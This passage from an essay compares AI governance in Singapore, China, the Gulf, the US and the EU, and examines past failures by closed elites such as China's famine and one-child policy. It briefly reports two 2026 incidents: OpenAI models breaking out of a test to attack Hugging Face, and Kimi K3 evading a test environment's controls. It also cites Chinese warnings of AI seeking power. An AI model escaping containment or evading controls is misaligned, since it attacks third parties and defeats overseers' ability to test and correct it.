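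The two quick policy reversals followed protests by voters. The dormitory outbreak was the clearest case of outsiders seeing a danger that officials had missed. These five famous errors suggest, but don't prove, that Singapore corrects mistakes faster when citizens are angry about them. The worst AI accidents might resemble the dormitory outbreak, because many of the people harmed would be foreigners or too young to vote.

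There may also be errors that nobody has found. A 2009 law requires a police permit even for a one-person protest, except in one designated park. A 2019 law lets any minister order people to attach a correction to a statement the minister considers false, though they can appeal to the courts. Ministers say this stops dangerous rumours. It could also discourage people from reporting a government failure before they have complete evidence, which early warnings nearly always lack.

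### An AI policy based on testing and persuasion

Singapore has governed AI mainly by advising companies and helping them test their systems. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, call this "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government influences businesses without binding them. The government published its first model framework in 2019 and later developed AI Verify, a set of tests that companies can use to check their own systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. When Allen and colleagues wrote in January 2025, Singapore had no general AI law and no sign of one coming. They thought the government's ability to legislate quickly still set Singapore apart, because companies know that ministers can turn advice into law if a danger becomes serious. Existing laws partly cover AI. In a reply to Parliament, the Ministry of Digital Development and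 Information (MDDI, 2025) listed those on personal data, workplace fairness and broadcasting.

A favourable account by the National University of Singapore's policy school, LKYSPP (2025), traces the method to self-driving cars. Regulators first let companies test cars under controlled conditions, then turned what they learned into voluntary standards, and adjusted the rules as problems appeared. The school's Araz Taeihagh calls this "adaptive governance". It suits a technology whose early failures are small and visible, such as a car that brakes too late on a test track, but is much less suitable for a failure that nobody survives to study. The account describes how the rules developed but does not measure how many accidents they prevented.

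The newest framework covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks on their own. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it at Davos in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Victims of an accident could therefore still sue, which helps if they can identify the responsible company and it can afford to pay for the damage.

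Members of Parliament from both sides have asked when voluntary guidance would give way to law. In a written question published in May, Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party asked what would trigger enforceable standards in high-risk sectors (MDDI, 2026). In July, Alex Yeo of the PAP asked for the thresholds behind a promise to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective" (MDDI, 2026). Teo has acknowledged that the errors and safety problems of agents "are honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026). In September, she compared AI to civil aviation, which has hundreds or thousands of safety standards, and said that AI would need something similar "in time to come" (AsiaOne, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, 2026).

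By early December 2026, much of the policy consisted of plans:

| Measure | Status | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Available since 2022 | No |
| Framework for AI agents | Published in January 2026 and updated in May | No, but ordinary liability applies |
| Stronger safeguards for high-risk uses | Under study in October | Undecided |
| National registry of AI agents | A possibility for later | Undecided |
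| Deployment spread over about a decade | A scenario Wong described in October | No |
| UN convention on AI safeguards | An idea for states to explore | Would require a treaty |
| Independent global auditor | Wong's proposal | No such body exists |
| International incident-reporting pilot | Wong's proposal, with no start date | Voluntary |

AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) describes a system that Singapore's central bank is developing with banks and AI companies. It would check an agent's identity and authority before a payment goes through, and keep a record for auditors. A government technology agency is also building an internal registry that names an officer responsible for each agent a ministry deploys. These are sensible measures against fraud and confusion, but they don't deal with a system capable enough to evade the checks. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards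 for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that government agencies had recorded no cyber attack by an unsupervised AI agent as of October. This isn't evidence that the safeguards work, because few such attacks may have been attempted.

Wong's most distinctive idea is to spread the transition over about a decade, so that displaced workers have time to retrain and find new jobs (Devaraj, 2026, *S'pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*). Companies could still lay people off, but he wants them to give notice so that unions can help. He also wants them to keep training junior staff, who learn from the routine tasks that AI is taking over. He thinks letting companies replace workers as fast as they can would cause mass unemployment worldwide and a strong backlash.

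Singapore is better placed to try this than most countries, because its unions, employers and ministers already negotiate together. But it controls only how fast its own companies adopt AI. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, the technology would be unrecognisable before Wong's transition ended. A bank that kept its junior staff would also have to compete with foreign banks that had dismissed theirs. Wong in effect concedes that Singapore can't follow this path far alone, since he hopes the world economy will eventually take it too.

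This explains why a government that prefers voluntary rules at home has asked for strict ones abroad. In September 2026 Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced models. Days later Balakrishnan, now speaking as foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan considered it too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

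In October Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and tighten its requirements over time (Zaidi, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*, 2026). He conceded that a binding global framework might take a long time, and suggested mandatory audits and independent boards for leading developers as earlier steps (AsiaOne, *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption*, 2026).

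His proposal for sharing incident reports is the most modest and perhaps the most useful. Airlines study near misses as well as crashes, and Wong wants governments and companies that use AI to do the same. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he pointed out that all anyone knows about the safety of the leading models comes from their developers. Countries would begin by agreeing on categories of incident and a secure way to exchange reports. But the meeting's hosts, Finland and Norway, promised only further expert talks. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), they did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted the pilot.

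The United States is a large obstacle to anything more ambitious. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the same General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" attempts at what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Singapore's diplomacy shows that an elite-led government can recognise AI's dangers and propose reasonable responses. But several democracies signed the same declaration, so we can learn little from the diplomacy about whether elite rule helped.

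### Virtue or outside pressure

Singapore's rulers may have governed well because the system selects good people, or because governing badly would have hurt them quickly. The country's trade is worth about three times its GDP. Foreign companies supply much of its investment, and they and the country's most skilled workers can move to Kuala Lumpur or Dubai. A government that confiscated businesses or let its courts cheat foreign investors would lose its income within a few years. These companies and workers punish bad policy even when the selectorate in Besley and Kudamatsu's model, the group that can remove a leader, does not.

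AI adds to this dependence, because a foreign government could restrict Singapore's AI plans with a single rule. Wong has said that countries as small as Singapore are unlikely to build the largest models, though they can lead in using them (quoted in The Star's *New Zealand and Singapore can collaborate more on AI*, 2026). In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, or to give them remote access to such chips. *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (Low, 2026) reports that the deputy prime minister said Singapore did not condone companies using their ties to it to get around foreign laws, and that officials were asking Washington to make access easier.

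Voters exert pressure too. In 2011 the PAP's share of the vote fell to 60%, its lowest since independence, and it lost a five-seat constituency, including the foreign minister's seat. Within about a year the government had cut ministers' pay by more than a third, sped up the building of flats and tightened the rules on hiring foreigners. Losing a few seats was enough to bring about these changes even though the party had never been close to losing power, which suggests that even quite unequal elections can discipline a government that expects to face more of them.

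Defenders of the elite can fairly reply that many small, open states had similar reasons to govern well and did not. In 1960 Jamaica, another English-speaking island under British rule, had almost exactly the same income per person as Singapore. Today Singapore's is more than ten times Jamaica's. Jamaica has been a democracy since independence, but it has still had decades of slow growth, debt and violent crime. Djibouti, which one party has governed since independence in 1977, is politically closer to Singapore. It also has a port on one of the world's busiest shipping routes, yet its income per person is below US$4,000.

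Outside pressure was therefore not enough. Singapore's early leaders chose to court foreign companies when many new states were nationalising them, and they built an honest civil service. Easterly and Pennings' high estimate for Lee Kuan Yew also suggests that leadership contributed. But Djibouti's ruling party is no more answerable to voters than the PAP, and small democracies such as Ireland and Denmark have also become rich. Singapore's success seems to be the work of unusually able leaders in a place where mistakes had serious consequences, but it does not show that making those leaders harder to remove improved their decisions.

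### Whether others could copy it

Many governments have tried to learn from Singapore, and China has sent thousands of officials there to study. In 1994 the two countries began building an industrial park in Suzhou modeled on Singapore, and Singapore's side held 65% of the developer. Local officials promoted their own rival park nearby, and by 2001 Singapore had cut its share to 35%. The park later prospered under Chinese control. Singapore's planners could pass on their methods for roads, zoning and training fairly easily, but they couldn't make local officials put the joint project ahead of their own.

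Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, also cites Singapore as a model. His government has reduced child deaths and petty corruption, but critics have ended up in prison or dead, and he won more than 99% of the vote in 2024. An autocrat can copy Singapore's tidy streets and defamation suits without copying the independent commercial courts and the risk of losing seats, which would limit his own power. Allen and colleagues call it an open question whether Singapore's approach to AI policy would work in economies of a different size with different regulatory cultures.

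A country's size matters particularly for transformative AI. Singapore's rulers must keep foreign investors, skilled migrants and at least some voters content. The government of the United States or China depends on outsiders far less, and one that controlled the leading AI systems might barely depend on them, because it could run its factories and laboratories without attracting investors or migrants. The pressures that helped keep Singapore's leaders honest would therefore be weakest in the states with the most power over AI.

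Singapore's incentives could also change. The funds Truitt describes give the state a stake in company profits, which until now have usually grown along with wages. If AI raised profits while making most workers unnecessary, Singapore could suffer Drago and Laine's intelligence curse, with shares in foreign AI companies taking the place of oil. But the same funds could support people who no longer earn wages, because the constitution lets the government spend up to half of their expected long-term returns, which already pay for about a fifth of its budget. How generous that support would be may depend on whether voters could still take seats from the PAP.

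## How authoritarian governments handle AI today

China's leaders face few of the outside pressures that Singapore's do. China is also the only autocracy whose companies build AI models close to the world's best, usually some months behind. It is therefore the best available evidence of how an authoritarian state uses real power over AI.

### Who makes Chinese AI policy

China's lead AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, and it was censoring the internet long before it regulated AI. The planning agency and the industry ministry promote AI companies, while a standards committee called TC260 writes technical tests. The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs a group on AI safety standards,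 and one of the group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the police ministry.

Outside experts have some influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how China's AI safety association gives a formal platform to well-connected figures such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Local officials also matter because they hand out offices, computing power and access to city leaders. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a Shanghai AI conference, reports that superiors judge these officials on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. These criteria give officials good reason to attract AI companies and little reason to delay the companies' products.

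Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI describes Chinese AI policy as layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). China handles political content mostly through binding regulations and catastrophic risk mostly through voluntary standards.

### Registration, tests and labels

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company whose public service could sway opinion or mobilise people must assess its security and file it with the CAC. The technical standard for these assessments, first published in 2024, sets numerical targets:

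1. Reviewers read at least 4,000 samples of the training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed dangers. At least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable.
3. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it is supposed to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

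The first group of dangers includes inciting subversion and harming national unity. Others include discrimination, stolen trade secrets and invasions of privacy. None involves an AI system escaping human control. A model can also pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That failure rate may be tolerable for insults or political remarks, which censors can delete later, but it would be reckless for instructions on making a pathogen.

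By the end of October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications built on models already filed, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services* (2026). Since September 2025, China has also required visible or embedded labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

China enforces its AI rules vigorously. The state news agency Xinhua reported that a recent campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps (*China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC also penalised Jianying and Jimeng AI, two apps owned by the large technology company ByteDance, for labelling violations. These totals measure enforcement activity, but not how much harmful material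 remained or how much legitimate speech the censors removed.

Many of the rules protect ordinary people. The campaign targeted false information, impersonation and material harmful to children. New rules on AI companions ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Regulators softened several other requirements in the final version. They had also softened the 2023 rules after companies and scholars objected, so they listen to criticism, at least from people they choose to consult.

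### Warnings about losing control

Chinese officials began writing about catastrophic risk earlier than many foreigners realise. In a safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, experts wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and the principle of "preventing loss of control" (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines asking developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. In July, Xi said AI should always remain under human control. A third version of the framework, published in September, covers agents and open-source models.

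The frameworks are guidance, and developers have few firm duties to prevent the dangers the frameworks describe. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who advises on Chinese AI policy, explained that the rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They rely mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government promptly.

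Voluntary promises have not filled the gap. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, though companies in other countries also had a patchy record. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, did not sign the second round of a domestic pledge.

Observers at the Shanghai conference gave different accounts of how far attitudes to safety had changed. Alvin Graylin found that people close to the regulators still used "safety" to mean security and control of information, and that most laboratories treated safety as a matter of compliance. Paul Triolo saw a maturing network of evaluators and thought Xi's speech was a turning point. But he found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most capable evaluator, could demand access to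 other companies' models before release. The laboratory also builds models that compete with theirs. The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin was describing regulators' priorities and Triolo was describing the growing expertise around them.

On November 3, an official at China's planning agency announced that the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The government had first put such a law on its legislative agenda in 2023, but Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that China still had no single national AI law.

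Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi* repeated the warning on its website on 27 November in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so publishing it was unlikely to have been a mistake.

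According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called the language on existential risk in Qing's essay the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But most of the essay concerns relations between countries. Qing criticises export controls and exclusive clubs of states, and proposes starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. He names no Chinese company or accident and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. In September, China's foreign ministry had dismissed American proposals to slow AI development as "fearmongering" (Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). President Trump also rejected the proposals.

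### The state's own use of AI

The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to systems the police or army use internally. China's 2021 privacy law does cover state agencies. These agencies must have legal authority to handle personal data, but they don't have to notify people if that would hinder their work. When an agency breaks the law, the usual remedy is an order from a higher agency, and citizens have no independent regulator to turn to.

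The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, shows how little this restrains the security services. Human Rights Watch examined its mobile app in 2019 and found that it directed officers to investigate lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Some of those investigated ended up in detention camps. Moscow police used facial recognition in 2019 to find and arrest Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but by then Russia had stopped obeying its rulings.

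Democracies also exempt much of their security work from AI rules. The European Union's AI Act bans some government uses, such as social scoring, and tightly limits live facial recognition by police, but it doesn't cover military or national security systems. A White House memorandum requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI, but it also exempts national security systems and lets officials waive its requirements. Sania and colleagues found that systems run directly by the executive, especially by security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. Veitch cites a European Commission adviser's point that trade-secret law can also shield the companies selling such systems from public review.

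The difference is clearer in civilian government. Amsterdam built a system called Slimme Check to identify suspicious welfare applications, tested it for bias and let outsiders study the results. The city abandoned the system when a pilot showed it was still biased. A welfare office in China could do the same, but wrongly flagged residents would find it much harder to force the office to act.

### Whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other

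*AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. It found that after unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras.

A factory closure might both cause protests and change what a government buys, so the researchers used the weather to isolate the effect of protests. People protest less in bad weather, and the weather has no obvious connection with a police department's plans to buy software. Places where the weather had favoured unrest still bought more facial recognition afterwards.

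Beraja and colleagues tested whether the purchases worked by looking at what happened the next time the weather favoured protest. Suppose that fine weather raises the number of protests from 10 to 14 in a city with little facial recognition, but only from 10 to 11 in a city with a lot. Something in the second city has weakened the usual link between weather and protest, though the cities may differ in other ways besides facial recognition. The researchers found this pattern, but they acknowledge that they could not estimate the technology's effect on unrest directly. Their protest data also come from news reports, so a city that bought more cameras might look calmer than it was if it also censored more news.

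The companies that won contracts also benefited, producing about 49% more software products over the following two years. Some of this software was for commercial customers, and the companies became more likely to export. Buying tools of repression therefore seems to have helped the industry rather than diverted it from more useful work. Government contracts also give companies access to data, which they can use to improve other products.

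In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same researchers found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. But the political scientist Eddie Yang found a limit to this feedback. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he trained AI to censor Chinese social media and found that it was less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been, because frightened people reveal less in the data. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people suddenly said what they thought.

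These studies concern AI used for facial recognition and censorship, which is far less capable than transformative AI would be. They support the claim that an autocracy can protect itself and promote innovation with the same money, but they don't show that the resulting AI industry is safe.

### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia show how quickly a few people can commit a country to AI. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both the AI company G42 and the investment fund MGX. In May 2025 the Emirates announced an AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, as much power as several large nuclear reactors produce. The same month, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company called Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both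 the fund and the company.

Governments are also deploying AI quickly in their own work. Abu Dhabi has set aside 13 billion dirhams (about US$3.5 billion) to run its whole administration with AI by 2027. The United Arab Emirates also plans to use AI to help draft laws, which officials expect to make the process 70% faster.

In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the governments that promote AI also oversee it. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority promotes the technology, enforces the privacy law and reports to the prime minister. The Emirates' federal privacy law exempts government bodies, and the national assembly can question ministers but only advise on legislation. The most effective outside check may be the United States, which licenses exports of the advanced chips that both countries need. But American officials use the licences mainly to keep the chips from China, so the licences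 do little to help an Emirati whom an algorithm has treated unfairly.

### American and European law

In the United States, the binding laws on frontier AI come from the states:

| Law | Main duties | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
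| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

These laws address catastrophic risk directly, but mostly by requiring companies to write plans and follow them. The fines are also small for companies this rich. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion when it went public, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In November, California announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

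Congress had passed no similar law as of early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum that states could exceed, and would recognise AI that improves itself as a source of catastrophic risk. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

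China already has some of the controls that Schiff wants, since its regulators can keep a chatbot off the market. They have used that power mainly to test what chatbots say.

The European Union has the broadest binding AI law. Developers of the largest models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Transparency duties followed in August 2026. But in July the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mills.

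### How the systems compare

Scoring these systems takes judgement, and the first table looks only at how they work.

| | China | Gulf monarchies | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of action | Fast on narrow rules, slow on a general law | Very fast on investment, slow on safety law | Some states quick, Congress slow | Slow, with delays |
| Technical content on catastrophe | Detailed warnings, few firm duties | Little in public | Safety plans, incident reports, later audits | Risk assessment and reduction for the largest models |
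| Enforcement | Strong against companies, weak against the state | At the rulers' discretion | Courts, but small fines | Large possible fines, short record |
| Public's ability to learn of failures | Poor | Poor | Fairly good, but dependent on disclosure | Fairly good |

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 support the last row. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed what had happened, and *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Escapes Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, used the details to argue that America pays too little attention to safety. In August, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around the controls of a testing environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, so foreign researchers found the problem.

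Private reporting to officials may work better in China. Since November 2025, operators of important infrastructure have had to report major cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within an hour, much sooner than American state laws require for AI incidents. Fast reports help officials contain a problem but do less to reveal the officials' own mistakes.

The next table applies the four standards for governing AI well.

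| | China | Gulf monarchies | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | Low to medium | Low | Low to medium | Medium |
| Sharing benefits | Medium | Medium for citizens, low for migrants | Low to medium | Medium |
| Respecting rights | Low | Low | Medium | Fairly high |
| Noticing and correcting mistakes | Low to medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

No system scores highly on preventing catastrophe, because none has shown it can stop a dangerous model in time. The EU leads because of its written duties, but most of the leading developers are elsewhere. The scores for sharing are the least certain. Chinese companies give away powerful models that anyone can download, and Xi has promised 5,000 AI training places to people from developing countries. But a model that anyone can download cannot be recalled if it proves dangerous. Sharing can also reduce privacy.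 One Chinese firm told Graylin it has free access to the records of about 300 million patients a year.

### Speed and regime security

The best argument that authoritarian governments can act faster on AI starts by comparing China with Europe. China published draft rules for chatbots in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and some of its main duties won't apply until December 2027, 80 months later. At METR's latest estimate of progress, the length of task that AI can complete would double once in China's four months and 22 times in Europe's 80. China's regulators also have staff, filing systems and influence over every large company. If Xi became convinced that a model was too dangerous to release, he could probably stop it within days, without waiting for a court or legislature to act.

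A defender can add that the priorities are changing. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the account by Graylin and colleagues, argues that Beijing has governed AI since 2023 without stifling development. Because Beijing has already built a system for one kind of danger, it could add tests for pathogens or loss of control fairly quickly. The September framework and the planned law may be steps toward this.

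The opposing case rests on China's priorities. China made tests of political content compulsory in 2023, but three years later it still relied largely on guidance to address loss of control of AI. It had the power to act faster throughout, and experts at the Cyberspace Administration of China had described the danger by September 2024, so gridlock and ignorance can't explain why political content came first. The same agency approves chatbots and runs censorship, and the security services escape most of the rules they help to write.

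The evidence favours this second explanation of the past, but that doesn't mean the Party will ignore catastrophic risk. Uncontrolled AI would threaten the Party's rule as well as people's lives, so even a regime that cares mainly about its own security has a strong reason to prevent it. The Party's interests diverge from the public's when AI does obey it. A surveillance system that did exactly what the Party wanted would satisfy Xi's demand for human control, but the people it watched would have no say in how the Party used it.

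## Closed elites and dangerous projects in the past

China's leaders have not yet had to handle an AI disaster, but closed elites have run many other dangerous projects. Five are documented well enough to compare: China's famine of 1959 to 1961, its one-child policy, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons, the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and the nuclear arsenals of democracies, which small groups control largely in secret. For each, we can ask what the people in charge knew, who could object, how the error became known and how long it took to correct.

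These cases are not a random sample, because historians have studied them closely for the great harm they did or risked. If closed elites ran 200 dangerous projects in the last century and 20 ended badly, the failure rate would be 10%, but anyone who looked only at the five best-known disasters would see a rate of 100%. Secrecy biases the record in the other direction by hiding some failures. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often closed elites fail, but we can use them to study how mistakes go uncorrected.

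### A famine with enough grain

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China quickly and move its farmers into communes. The famine that followed killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. The government blamed the weather, but Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the countryside as a whole had enough food. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, villages kept an average of about 2,300 calories per person per day. Preventing mass death required an average of roughly 800 calories across adults, children and the old. Mass starvation was therefore possible only if some places had far less food than others.

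Only in the famine years were death rates higher in provinces that grew more grain per person. Meng and colleagues trace this pattern to how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota before the harvest, using output figures that were often two or more years old, and could not easily lower it if the crop was poor. They also took a larger share from fertile regions. The table follows an example from the study, in which two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of grain and the city grows none.

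| Region | Normal harvest | Fixed quota | Kept in a normal year | Bad harvest (20% lower) | Kept in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile | 250 | 106 | 144 | 200 | 94 |
| Less fertile | 170 | 29 | 141 | 136 | 107 |

In the bad year, the fertile region goes hungry even though it grows twice what it needs. The country has 336 tons, enough to give each region and the city 112 tons, but the city receives about 135 tons, as usual.

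Official harvest figures from the period are unreliable, so Meng and colleagues also estimated harvests from weather, soil, land area and population. As a further check, they counted how many people born in each county around the time of the famine were still alive in 1990, and the pattern held. Greater zeal for Mao's policies can't explain it either, because the fertile provinces were, if anything, less zealous. By a rough calculation, the rigid quotas account for 32% to 43% of the deaths, and other causes for the rest.

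Local officials hid grain to feed their villages or exaggerated harvests to impress their superiors. The rationale for the quotas was that ignoring local reports gave officials less reason to lie. But the central government then needed good information of its own, and it had been weakening its ability to get any. A political purge in 1957 removed many of the statisticians who projected harvests. The seven or so men on the Standing Committee made nearly all decisions about grain, and Mao also cut their meetings from twice a week to six times a year.

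The leaders received a warning in time. In July 1959, at a Party meeting in the mountain resort of Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap and raised the possibility of famine. Mao removed him from his post. Li, Mao's secretary, who lost his own post after the meeting, recalls in *No Dissent* that "no one had the courage to defend" Peng and his allies. That autumn the state took a share of the harvest about 28% larger than the year before, and deaths peaked the following spring. The government began a systematic response only in the summer of 1960. It ended the famine in 1961 by sending grain to the villages, running down 30 million tons of reserves and importing more than it exported.

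Criticising Mao remained dangerous even after the facts were clear. China Books Review (2026) describes a conference of 7,000 officials in 1962 at which Peng Zhen, a senior leader, said that responsibility ran from Mao down to the lowest branch secretary. The head of state, Liu Shaoqi, also criticised the Great Leap. Mao purged both men in the Cultural Revolution, which began four years later.

An honest AI adviser might have helped with the harvest figures, but Peng Dehuai had already given Mao accurate information, and Mao punished him for it. AI could also make a rigid rule more dangerous. If a single system allocated food or medicine across a country, one wrong assumption would affect every town at once, and local officials might be unable to overrule it.

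### The missile scientist's population forecast

China's one-child policy came from a government that was trying to be more scientific. After Mao died in 1976, his successors wanted rapid growth and trusted engineers such as Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in the Soviet Union. Song's patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser, according to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that the resources and prestige of defence science helped Song persuade China's leaders that they had no option but to limit almost every couple to one child. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), she traces the policy's core ideas to Western science. Song borrowed heavily from the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* predicted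 that the world would exhaust its resources within a century if growth continued.

Song's group claimed that China, which then had almost a billion people, should have 700 million or fewer by about 2080. That would require women to have close to one child each. If every couple has one child, each generation is half the size of the one before, so four grandparents have two children and one grandchild between them. The calculation depends on assumptions about birth and death rates, and China lacked reliable population data. Whether 700 million was the right number of people was largely a moral question that no calculation could settle, of the kind Dahl thought technical experts had no special ability to answer.

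Liang Zhongtang, a self-taught demographer, warned at the time that the policy would leave China with too few workers and too many old people, and that farmers would not accept it. According to Marketplace (2010), an American radio programme that summarised Greenhalgh's research, the leaders acknowledged some of these risks but considered economic growth more important. Liang told Marketplace that he first met Song at a conference in 1979, when hardly anyone had a computer. Song could calculate a hundred years of population figures within an hour. Liang saw how much this impressed the officials and guessed that Song would win.

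Song's forecasts may have justified the one-child policy more than they caused it. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) point out in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* that the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before his projections became influential. A ruler who can choose among experts may pick the one whose model supports what he already wants to do.

The policy also reduced births by less than its defenders claimed. Births per woman had already fallen from nearly six around 1970 to about 2.75 by the end of the decade, under an earlier campaign that was also highly coercive. At least 70% of the fall between 1970 and the 2010s came before the one-child policy began. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, many of them against the patient's will.

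Officials later said that the policy had prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced this number to a study that extended the straight-line trend in China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970. On that trend, the rate in 1998 would have been 28.4 births per 1,000 people. In 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory programme, the average had fallen to 22.0 by 1998. The study had also estimated 338 million prevented births since 1970, not 400 million since 1980.

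In 1984 Liang persuaded China's leadership to test an alternative in Yicheng, a northern county, by letting couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births. By the 2000 census, Yicheng's birth rate was below the national average. Leading demographers appealed for a change of policy in 2004, 2009 and 2015. The one-child policy ended in January 2016, which Wang, Gu and Cai (2016) judge to be at least a decade late in *The End of China's One-Child Policy*. They blame leaders who had made population control part of their claim to rule, and a bureaucracy that had become entrenched by enforcing it. Local officials who missed their birth targets could lose a promotion however fast their economies grew. Greenhalgh adds that leaders came to see the policy as a "terrible mistake" but felt unable to tell the public.

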